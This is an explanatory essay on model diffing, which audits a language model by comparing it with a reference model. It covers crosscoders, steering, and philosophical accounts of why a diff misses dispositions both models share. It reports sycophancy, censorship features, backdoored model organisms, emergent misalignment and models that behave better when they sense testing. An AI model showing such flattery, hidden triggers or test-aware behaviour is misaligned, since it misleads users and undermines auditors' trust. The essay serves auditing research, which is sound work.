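# The choice of reference model in model diffing, and the dispositions both models share

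## Model diffing and the role of the reference model

Model diffing is a way of auditing an AI model by comparing it with another one. The auditor looks for differences between the model being audited (the target model) and a second model (the reference model) in their outputs, in the numbers they compute while producing those outputs, or in their weights. The name comes from "diff", a programming tool that lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file. Safety researchers mainly use the method to look for harmful dispositions in language models. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions have not come up yet. The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of target, because a disposition that both models share won't show up as a difference.

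### Training stages and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths (the weights) change during training. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result a base model. A base model continues text, so it doesn't necessarily answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well produce more quiz questions, because pages of quiz questions tend to continue that way.

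Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, so that after enough pairs of questions and answers it replies "Lima" when asked for the capital of Peru. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples, and receives a reward for good ones and a penalty for bad ones. In mathematics, a program can check the final number and assign the reward automatically.

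Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, such as the one saved after SFT and before reinforcement learning. Most developers who release their weights release only the last checkpoint, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published all of theirs, along with the training data. Their larger base model, with 32 billion weights, took about 47 days to produce on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs of each stage to find good settings.

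### Activations, features and steering

When a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model often used in this research, each list has 2,304 numbers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the entries one by one reveals little. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the activations that combine many units and represent a recognisable concept. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found a feature that becomes active when the model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek.

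Nobody has to think of the bridge beforehand to find such a feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns a dictionary of directions from one model's activations. It rewrites each activation *h* as a weighted sum of dictionary entries,

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

where the *d*'s are the directions and nearly all of the weights *z* are zero for any given token. Training balances two pressures, one towards an accurate reconstruction and one towards few active entries. The entries arrive without labels, so researchers read the passages that activate an entry most strongly and work out what those passages have in common. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic identified entries for Rosalind Franklin, for lithium, for immunology and for function calls in computer code.

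A label is a guess about what the direction does. Researchers test the guess by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model runs. Refusal is the usual example. Researchers average a model's activations over requests it refuses, then subtract the average over similar requests it answers to get a direction *v*. They then replace an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Adding the direction pushes the model towards refusing, and removing it pushes the model towards complying. Barez and colleagues treat such a result only as evidence that the direction influences behaviour. Steering along one direction does not rule out that the model also represents refusal elsewhere.

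### Where model diffing came from

Most older methods for comparing neural networks produce a score for how similar two networks' activations are as a whole, which is of little use to an auditor. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of listing the differences concept by concept, to make safety audits easier, to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, who led that team, presented the idea at a safety workshop in Iceland the following year.

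*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), gave an early public description of model diffing. Hubinger described an overseer who follows a model through training and sees at each step which high-level concepts have changed. The post also describes an exercise that the Clarity team called the auditing game. One researcher tampers with an image classifier, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a second researcher, given only the altered network, has to work out what the first one did. The game would presumably be much easier with the original network as a reference.

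The current wave of model diffing work began in October 2024, when Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary learned from two or more models together. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has a separate decoder vector for each model, giving the direction that represents the feature in that model. A penalty during training shrinks vectors that are of little use for their model. If a feature's vector is close to zero in one model, the feature counts as exclusive to the other. The team trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. Most features were shared, and between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. The team could not easily interpret most of the exclusive features, and it presented the note as preliminary.

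The term has since broadened. *Diff Mining* (2026) still defines model diffing as the study of how a model's internals change during fine-tuning, although its own technique uses the probabilities that the models assign to possible next tokens. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a procedure that doesn't examine either model's internals, in which a language model reads many pairs of responses to the same prompts and lists the systematic differences. The broader sense is the useful one here because all of these methods need a reference model, and it can be poorly chosen in any of them.

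### What auditors hope to gain

Much of the appeal of model diffing is that it leaves less to examine. Reviewers don't recheck a million lines of code to approve an update that changes 50 of them, and Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) proposes treating new models the same way. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argue in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that the changes from fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes. The Claude 3 Sonnet result offers limited support for this, since the features exclusive to the fine-tuned model made up about half a per cent of the dictionary.

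Model diffing can also reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. A standard evaluation measures only what its designers chose to measure, so it can miss an unexpected tendency. The usual example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. Dumas and colleagues, and Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that a comparison with the previous version might have caught the change before release. This remains a conjecture, since nobody ran that diff. Diffing has been used in practice at least once. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used it for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, to track how the model's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training.

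Model diffing saves less work than the comparison with software suggests. One diff can produce thousands of candidate features, and Anthropic warns that only a small fraction may matter for safety. Some candidates will also be false, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and a dictionary method may then classify the old concept as new.

The analogy also has a more basic gap. A programmer can read only the 50 changed lines because somebody has already reviewed the rest, but a base model has had no comparable review. Anthropic's illustration, in which an editor checks new encyclopedia entries against the current, trusted edition, likewise depends on the existing edition being trustworthy. Dumas and colleagues concede in a footnote that base models can probably already show some of the worrying behaviours, including sycophancy. They reply that fine-tuning likely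 changes how often a behaviour occurs and what triggers it, and that a diff could detect that change. This is fair, but it covers only the dispositions that fine-tuning changes.

### Four cases

An auditor who compares a model with a reference to learn whether it has some disposition may face four possible situations, which a real example helps to tell apart. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their crosscoder found a feature exclusive to Qwen that they named "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing the feature made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do, and amplifying it made Qwen produce strongly pro-government statements. They also compared DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built on a Qwen base model, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B,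 and found a feature in the DeepSeek model that works the same way.

| | The reference has the disposition | The reference lacks the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| **The target has the disposition** | Censorship in line with the Party; target DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, reference Qwen3-8B. A diff would treat the feature as shared and leave it off the list of differences. | Censorship in line with the Party; target Qwen3-8B, reference Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The diff lists a feature exclusive to the target. |
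| **The target lacks the disposition** | Human–assistant exchanges at odds with those Claude is meant to have; target Claude 3 Sonnet, reference its base model. The diff lists features exclusive to the reference, as Lindsey and colleagues found. | Censorship in line with the Party; target GPT-OSS-20B, reference Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A diff would have nothing to list. |

The top-right and bottom-left entries come from comparisons that researchers carried out. The other two are predictions based on the same features, since nobody in this work compared the two Chinese models with each other, or the two American ones.

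An auditor who reads the list of differences will find nothing when both models have a disposition, just as when neither does, and so will miss the shared disposition. The crosscoder's dictionary still contains the shared feature, but the Llama–Qwen dictionary has 131,072 features, over 100,000 of them shared, and nothing singles this one out for attention. The problem can appear when only the reference model changes. Comparing DeepSeek's model with GPT-OSS-20B reveals its censorship feature, but comparing the same model with Qwen3-8B would not.

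It can be hard to decide which cell a disposition belongs in. One example is the habit of dropping a correct answer because the user has written "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested six base models and their post-trained versions, and found that most of the base models follow such cues when the question is plain text. In chat format, four of the six base models could barely answer the questions correctly, so they had few correct answers to drop, and the habit looked like a product of post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), by contrast, reports that base models almost never follow such cues. An auditor using a base model as the reference could therefore put the habit in either cell of the top row, depending on how the test presents the question.

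### The possible references

The base model is the most common reference, and comparing the target with it shows what post-training changed. It is not always available, however, and Alibaba has not released one for Qwen3 32B. A checkpoint from partway through training narrows the comparison to the stages after it, as when the interpretability company Goodfire compared OLMo 2 1B before and after its final round of reinforcement learning. An earlier release is the natural choice for a developer about to ship an update, and it suits the GPT-4o example. A model from another family, such as Llama when the target is Qwen, has a different developer and different training, so it can reveal what all of one developer's models have in common. A purpose-built twin is a model that the auditor trains to match the target in everything except one ingredient, such as a suspect set of training examples, to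 see what that ingredient does.

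## What it means for two models to share a disposition

Whether a reference model has the disposition an auditor is looking for depends on whether the auditor means the model's behavior or its internals. Two models can flatter users equally often through different internal processes, and they can also represent flattery in the same way when only one of them flatters users. A claim that two models share a disposition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether they share the behavior, the internals, or both.

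### Four levels of sharing

| Level | Two models share something at this level if | How a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour** | they behave the same way, about equally often, on the same prompts | Run both models on one set of prompts and compare the rates |
| **Prompted behaviour** | they behave the same way once each has a prompt that suits it | Adapt the format, examples or role to each model, then compare the rates |
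| **Feature** | both represent the same concept in their activations | Look in each model for a direction that responds to the same text |
| **Mechanism** | the feature also has the same effect on what both models write | Steer each model along the direction and compare what changes |

Let *p*(*x*) be the share of the target model's responses to prompt *x* that show the behaviour, and *q*(*x*) the same share for the reference model. The models share the behaviour over a set of prompts if *p*(*x*) ≈ *q*(*x*) across the set. For prompted behaviour, the researcher may rework the prompt for each model, so the condition becomes *p*(*u*(*x*)) ≈ *q*(*v*(*x*)), where *u* is the reworking for the target and *v* the one for the reference. A mild reworking is to put a question in chat format for one model and in plain "Question: … Answer:" text for the other.

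A disposition is expressed in a given test if the behaviour appears under the test's conditions, and latent if the behaviour would appear only under conditions the test leaves out. For example, if a model writes insecure code only when the prompt mentions a certain year, that disposition is latent in any test whose prompts don't mention the year. A feature alone is not a disposition, because it may have no effect on the output. A model must represent deception to follow the plot of *Othello*, but it can do so without any tendency to deceive.

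### Recruitment

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often stop partway, write "Wait" and try another approach. This habit, called backtracking, separates the feature level from the mechanism level unusually clearly. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies it in a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers ran the reasoning model's working through both that model and the original Llama, and recorded the activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. Subtracting the average activation over the whole text gave one direction per model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would almost always score close to zero.

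The team then steered both models with each direction. The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own direction did, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two models therefore share a feature that has different effects in each. The direction doesn't simply raise the probability of the word "wait", but it is far from a full explanation of backtracking. It is active in many places where no backtracking follows, and the reasoning model sometimes backtracks without it. The result comes from a single pair of models.

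In recruitment, a fine-tuned model takes a feature that its base model already had and uses it in new contexts. This seems to be common in this area, and *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) cites five earlier studies as evidence that reasoning fine-tuning repurposes existing representations. What fine-tuning adds can vary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that steering can make base models use various kinds of reasoning steps. In those cases, the path from feature to output already exists, and fine-tuning mostly has to teach the model when to use it. For backtracking, however, fine-tuning appears to add the path itself.

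The statement that backtracking was "already present in pretraining" is true only of a feature. The behaviour was absent and, as far as steering can show, so was the mechanism. Ward and colleagues suggest that base models may have "latent reasoning capabilities" that fine-tuning extracts. Their use of "latent" is looser than the one here, because bringing out the behaviour takes further training, not just a different prompt.

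### Sycophancy and other cue-induced biases

Naming the level also helps to reconcile two findings about base models. *Many Biases, One Circuit* found that most of them follow misleading cues in plain text, while *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* found that four out of five hardly ever do.

The latter study, from July, covers seven kinds of misleading cue in multiple-choice questions. In one, the user suggests an answer. In others, the prompt contains an irrelevant fact that points to a wrong option, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier turn in which the assistant has already chosen wrongly. The model answers each question with and without the cue, giving a single letter and no reasoning. A model that answers correctly without the cue flips if it gives the cue's answer when the cue is present, and resists if it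 still answers correctly. The researchers gave each base model and its instruct version (the post-trained model that follows instructions) the same prompts, so that only the weights differed.

Llama's base model flipped 11 times and its instruct version about 5,950 times. Raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because the base models answered fewer questions correctly in the first place and so had fewer chances to flip. The study's totals also allow a fairer comparison, with flips as a share of all the cases in which a model either flipped or resisted:

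| Model family | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 24% |

The contrast holds in four model families. OLMo's public checkpoints also show when the change happens. Of the questions the model got right without the cue, it flipped its answer on 5.3% as a base model and 57.7% after SFT, the largest jump between any two stages. This result comes from one model, and other developers' SFT data may have a different effect.

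Qwen's base model, by contrast, flips more than its instruct version, so comparing the two would show post-training reducing the habit. An auditor might take that as good news, even though the instruct model still flips in a quarter of cases. Alibaba used earlier Qwen instruct models to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it, so the researchers suggest that the base model may have picked up habits from post-trained models, though their experiment cannot test this.

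All of these figures measure behaviour on the same prompts. The plain-text result in *Many Biases, One Circuit* is about prompted behaviour, so both studies can be right. "Base models are not sycophantic" is too broad a conclusion from the table.

A base model could also have features that represent the cues without acting on them. Base models flip too rarely to supply many examples, so the researchers took the prompts on which the instruct model had flipped or resisted, ran them through the base model, and looked for a direction in its activations that separated the two groups. They repeated this with the cues removed, because the questions on which a model flips may simply be harder. They measured separation as the chance that a randomly chosen flipped case scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen resisted one, with 0.5 equal to guessing.

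In the four families other than Qwen, the cue added between 0.01 and 0.09 to this score, and for Mistral the gain was indistinguishable from zero. The base and instruct models' directions also had little in common, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10. The instruct models' own directions beat guessing by 0.20 to 0.31, and the researchers conclude that post-training amplifies the signal three- to fivefold. That ratio is overstated, because the base figure excludes the effect of question difficulty and the instruct figure doesn't.

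Cues that consist of the user's own suggestion are an exception to the averages, and they matter for sycophancy in the everyday sense. With this kind of cue, the base models scored 0.70, against 0.54 without it, and the instruct models scored 0.83. For five other kinds of cue, the base models averaged 0.54, against 0.52 without the cue. Base models thus seem to register that a user favours an answer, even where they don't act on it, and to barely register the other cues in this way.

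The study provides less evidence about mechanism. Subtracting the direction during a run restored the right answer in 7–20% of the instruct models' flips, compared with under 5% for a random direction, so the direction does affect their answers. The researchers did not steer the four base models that rarely flip, so it is unknown whether strengthening the weak signal in those models could affect their answers.

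Qwen's base and instruct models both flip often, but their directions had an average cosine of only 0.19, which suggests that two models can behave alike even when their features differ. This is weak evidence, because the base model's direction came from the questions on which the instruct model flipped, and the base model may flip on different questions.

### Predicting misalignment before fine-tuning

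A model can also lack a disposition and still acquire it easily. Emergent misalignment is an example. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, a model may give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It does so on some questions much more than on others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model before fine-tuning contains information about which questions those will be.

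One study fine-tuned two Qwen models with 32 billion weights on insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and chemistry answers from a public forum. The test questions included 320 about harmful subjects and 1,414 like those ordinary users ask. Each fine-tuned model answered every question 50 or 100 times, and a language model rated the answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100.

On each of the two question sets, the fine-tuned models' scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the pretrained base model's scores on the same questions, so the base model's scores account for roughly 9% of the variation between questions. On an older set of 24 questions, none of the 16 fine-tuned models had average scores that correlated significantly with the base model's. The base model had to receive its questions in "Question: … Answer:" form, so these results concern prompted behaviour.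 They suggest that the models overlap modestly in which questions draw harmful answers, but usually differ in their overall level of harm.

For the other comparison, Zhang and colleagues recorded the earlier model's activations on each question, before it began to answer, and projected them onto 150 random directions. A regression on these projections predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in the later harmlessness scores. The prediction worked with activations from either the base model or the instruct model from which the fine-tuning started.

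The directions are random, and the regression may be picking up the subject of the question, so this result does not show that the base model already contains a misaligned feature. A question about medication leaves more room for harmful advice than one about fonts, whichever model answers it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a pretrained model from another family as a control for their score comparison, and the same control would help here. They also point out that the earlier model cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, different narrow datasets would produce nearly the same pattern of scores across questions, and they do not. The study supports a shared susceptibility to some kinds of question, but an auditor who compared the fine-tuned model with its predecessor would still be right to list the misalignment itself as new.

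### Comparing models neuron by neuron

Individual neurons might reveal which parts of the earlier model a new behaviour uses, which random directions cannot do. These neurons are in a part of each layer called the MLP. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by how active it is, to the activations that pass to later layers. A fine-tuned model has the same neurons in the same places as its base version, so a researcher can compare them one by one without first learning a dictionary of features.

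Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds as well as what activates it. This is their answer to the usual objection that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct becomes active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

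In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model. They used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Some had backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Others showed emergent misalignment or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they seem unrelated to it. The main finding was that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining.

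This extends the idea of recruitment from reasoning to the flaws auditors care about. It applies at the feature level, since a neuron can keep its function while later layers respond to it differently, as seems to happen with backtracking. Reuse also doesn't make a new flaw invisible, since Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. But fine-tuning introduced those flaws, so the base version is a reference that doesn't display them. A flaw that the base version already displayed would be a harder test.

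### Hard cases

A base model can continue a speech by almost any character, including a con artist or a murderous robot. If every prompt counts as suitable, it shares every disposition with every other competent model at the level of prompted behaviour, because a prompt can dictate the words to repeat. This level is only useful if the researcher fixes the permitted reworkings *u* and *v* in advance and excludes those that supply the behaviour. A disposition also includes the conditions under which the behaviour occurs, so writing threats after a page of a villain's dialogue is a different disposition from writing threats in reply to "I am bored". The two may still share a feature, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) links such misalignment to features that represent personas.

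Chat formats can also make it hard to tell whether a base model shares a trait with its fine-tuned version. Developers wrap each conversation in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and a base model may never have seen that template. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that the template itself can carry a fine-tuned behaviour over to unrelated questions, because it appears in the training examples and in every later conversation. If so, the trait depends on a template that means little to the base model, and its absence there is inconclusive. A similar problem arose in the July study. When the prompt contained a misleading argument, base models rarely produced a readable answer letter, so Llama's base model yielded 41 usable cases against 1,351 for its instruct version, and OLMo's yielded none. In such cases,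 it is sensible to record the result at the behaviour level as "unknown" and then test the base model in a format it can handle.

Two models can both represent a concept that only one of them acts on. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) reports that base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but only the instruct models refuse because of it. The base models share a concept that refusal depends on, but it would be odd to say they share a disposition to refuse, since fine-tuning supplied the connection between the two. The same reasoning applies to less welcome traits. If two models both represent the fact that they are being tested, but only one behaves better when it is, an auditor who checks only whether both have the feature will miss this important difference in behavior.

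## Why a comparison does not show what both models share

If two models share a disposition in behaviour, feature and mechanism alike, a diff between them will leave it out. A better dictionary or a more sensitive test would not help, because the gap comes from the kind of question a comparison answers. The argument runs as follows:

1. A diff helps to explain why the target, rather than the reference, behaves as it does.
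2. Only something that differs between the two models can explain that.
3. A cause that both models have does not differ between them, however much it contributes to the target's behaviour, so the diff leaves it out.
4. The diff would look the same if neither model had the cause.
5. A disposition's absence from the diff is therefore no evidence that the target lacks it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that only a difference can explain a difference. Philosophers have examined this claim closely, and it holds up well, but the argument's conclusion is slightly too strong.

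### Why this rather than that

People often ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the right answer depends on what the other thing is. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls the other thing the foil. One of his examples is a famine in India. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one rather than some other country that was just as dry. That may be because the Indian government failed to store enough food. Both the drought and the lack of reserves helped cause the famine, and the foil only determines which of them answers the question.

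In model diffing, the reference model is the foil, the case with which the other model is contrasted. Lipton's rule is that an explanation of a contrast must cite a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had the disease. If Jones had it too, it can't explain why only Smith developed paresis, although Smith would not have paresis without it.

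Lipton was arguing against a looser rule from David Lewis, which requires only that an explanation cite a cause of the effect that would not have caused the foil. Lewis's rule would allow shared causes as explanations. For example, a flattery feature in the target makes the target flatter users but could not make the reference do so, because the reference has its own copy. Lipton's objection, which seems decisive, is that the same reasoning would make Smith's syphilis a good explanation even when both men had syphilis, since Smith's infection could not have given Jones paresis.

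Lipton concedes that his rule is too simple, because two cases nearly always differ in several ways and the rule does not determine which difference to cite. Anyone comparing Qwen with Llama faces this problem. But solving it would only help them choose among the differences, and would not identify causes that both models share.

An explanation can also leave out a cause without denying that it is one. In an example from Hilton (1991), the United States would not have dropped the atomic bomb on Japan if the two countries had not been at war. But someone who asks why it dropped the bomb is usually comparing what happened with a war in which it didn't, so the war becomes background. An auditor who reads only the differences between two models likewise treats everything they share as background.

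Lipton suggests that the foil is usually a stand-in. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones has paresis mostly wants to know about Smith, and what would have been different if he had stayed well. Nobody can observe a healthy Smith, so Jones takes his place. Similarly, auditors care about the target model, and their ideal reference would be the same model without the harmful disposition. A reference that also has the disposition cannot stand in for that model.

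### Causes that are always present

Experiments have the same limit. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described the method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance, present in only one of them. If the effect occurs only in that case, the circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of the cause. A diff against a checkpoint comes close to this design, because the two models have the same history up to the checkpoint and only the target was trained further.

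Mill saw that the method cannot isolate the effect of a cause that is never absent. A pendulum swings because of the earth's pull, but nobody can remove the earth to see how the pendulum would behave without it. His example of heat is closer to diffing. If an experimenter tries to find the effect of heat on a body by subtracting the effects of its other properties, the subtraction may remove part of the effect of heat too, because every body has some heat in it, including any used to measure those other properties. Subtracting a base model from its post-trained version has the same flaw, because it also removes whatever pretraining contributed to the harmful behaviour.

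For causes that nobody can remove, Mill proposed varying the cause's strength and checking whether the effect varies with it. Steering a feature up and down inside the target model is a modern equivalent. It needs no reference model, but the auditor must already know which feature to steer.

### Choosing the contrast

Lipton's claim is about explanation, but Jonathan Schaffer's *Contrastive Causation* (2005) treats causation itself as contrastive. On his view, a full causal claim has four parts: *c* rather than *c*\* causes *e* rather than *e*\*. The usual test is whether *e*\* would have happened if *c*\* had.

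*Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) applies this to coat colour in guinea pigs. Animals with the gene pair BB or Bb are black, and animals with bb are white. Having BB rather than bb causes an animal to be black rather than white, but having BB rather than Bb does not, because the animal would have been black either way. A geneticist who compared only BB animals with Bb animals would find that genes made no difference to colour.

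In his later work on the law, Schaffer gives the example of a boy who drowns while a lifeguard naps. The nap made a difference compared with keeping watch, but presumably none compared with wandering off to smoke a cigarette. Schaffer argues that courts should compare what the defendant did with lawful conduct, so the comparison with smoking is irrelevant. Model diffing has no such convention for choosing the reference model. If an auditor compares a flattering model with an equally flattering earlier release, the comparison will not reveal the flattery, because the two models do not differ in that respect.

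Schaffer's view is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* observes that most philosophers assume a causal claim has just two parts, a cause and an effect, though few defend the assumption. The argument about diffs doesn't depend on whether he is right. If causation has only two parts, the shared factor is one of the causes of the target's behaviour, and a list of differences omits it.

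### How much a clean diff is worth

A diff that doesn't list a disposition can still be some evidence that the target lacks it. How much depends on how likely the reference is to share the disposition. Let *r* be the probability that the reference has the disposition if the target does, and let *s* be the probability that the diff detects the disposition when only the target has it. If the target has the disposition, the probability that the diff misses it is

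*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*).

If the target lacks the disposition, and the method raises no false alarms, the diff is certain not to attribute it to the target.

Suppose an auditor initially sees a 20% chance that the target has some disposition, and uses a method with *s* = 0.8. With a distantly related reference, for which *r* is 0.1, the formula gives 0.28, and a clean diff lowers the auditor's estimate to about 7%. With a close relative, for which *r* is 0.9, the formula gives 0.92, and a clean diff lowers the estimate only to about 19%. The fifth step of the argument is exactly true when *r* is 1 and nearly true for close relatives, which also give the shortest and most readable diffs.

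### A worked example

Suppose a model flatters users on 35% of test prompts. Of these 35 points, 20 come from pretraining, 10 from SFT on responses written by an earlier release that flattered people (a hereditary trait, in other words), and 5 from reinforcement learning. The sources simply add up. An auditor could compare the model with any of three references:

| Reference | Reference's score | Difference from the target | Part of the target's 35 points left out |
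|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| SFT checkpoint | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Model from another family | 12 | 23 | 12 |

The target is the same in every row, yet depending on the reference, the result could look like a minor side effect of reinforcement learning or a serious fault. All the differences are correct. The 15-point difference is what post-training added, and the 5-point difference is what reinforcement learning added. The 23-point difference is harder to interpret because it doesn't match any combination of the three sources. At least 8 of those points must come from pretraining, since post-training added only 15. A reference that scored 35 would make the difference zero, and one that scored 50 would make the target look like an improvement.

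The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a similar point about heredity in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, a reprint of a 1974 paper). The paper discusses a standard technique that divides the variation in a trait across a population into portions for genes, environment and the interaction between them. The portion for genes can be small either because genes have little effect on the trait or because they have a large effect but everyone in the population carries the same versions. The technique cannot distinguish these cases. A diff has the same limitation because it is in effect an analysis of variation in a population of two models.

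### When causes interact

The example also assumed that each source adds a fixed number of points whatever the others do. Lewontin illustrates this assumption with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks each man laid divides the credit fairly. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, dividing the credit by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd, because neither man could have built the wall alone.

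Stages of training can depend on each other, as the bricks and mortar do. Suppose that pretraining text full of flattering dialogue has no effect on the model's answers until chat training teaches it to answer users. The target still scores 35, but the base model now scores 0. The table below gives the scores in both cases, including those of two hypothetical models whose pretraining text left out the flattering dialogue.

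| Flattering text in pretraining? | Post-training? | Score if the causes add | Score if they interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes (the base model) | No | 20 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 15 | 15 |
| Yes (the target) | Yes | 35 | 35 |

In the interacting case, a comparison with the base model gives a difference of 35, so the whole behaviour looks new. An auditor who has only the base model and the target would naturally attribute all of it to post-training. The developer might then replace the chat data, but the new chat training would bring out the same 20 points. Comparing the target with a model that had the same post-training but not the flattering text would reveal the mistake, since that model scores 15 in both cases.

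It also no longer makes sense to divide the score between the flattering text and post-training. Removing the text would lower the score by 20 points and removing post-training would lower it by 35, which adds up to 55 points when the total is only 35.

The interaction helps an auditor who only wants to know whether the target behaves badly, because the behaviour now appears in the diff. The second step of the argument still holds, because both models have the pretraining factor and so it cannot explain why one flatters and the other doesn't. But "new since the base model" sounds like a claim about where the behaviour came from, and here that claim would be mostly false.

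### Context confusion

Recent fine-tuning experiments show both a large shared starting level and an interaction of this kind. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on data that is sensible in its own setting. One dataset covered choosing animals by sex for farming and breeding, another described dangerous acts factually, such as animals leaping from high cliffs, and a third encouraged researchers to keep and share their data. Each dataset had 1,000 question-and-answer pairs.

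The team then asked similar-looking questions in settings where the same advice would be harmful, such as equality at work, people's physical safety and users' privacy. A language model scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and a score of 70 or more counted as misaligned. The results for two of the three subjects were as follows:

| Starting model | Physical safety, before → after | Change in points | Gender equality, before → after | Change in points |
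|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.8% → 31.4% | +5.6 | 3.0% → 43.6% | +40.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.9% → 27.2% | +6.3 | 3.4% → 51.1% | +47.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.9% → 18.3% | +11.4 | 0.6% → 34.4% | +33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.3% → 17.0% | +10.7 | 1.6% → 29.2% | +27.6 |

The change is a good guide to the final level for gender equality, because the models started near zero, but a poor one for physical safety. On physical safety, the Llama models changed least and ended up worst, with about four-fifths of their final rate already present before fine-tuning. An auditor who ranked the four models by how much they changed would therefore put them in nearly the reverse of the right order.

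Some diffs would list an improvement in a model that still gives misaligned answers. For example, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the data-sharing examples halved its rate of misaligned answers to physical-safety questions, from 20.9% to 10.4%.

The study's charts label the starting models "Base", but all four were already instruction-tuned. The Llama models' high starting rates could therefore come from pretraining or from Meta's post-training, and the experiment can't separate the two. The rates also come from questions that the team deliberately made difficult, so they don't estimate how often these models endanger ordinary users.

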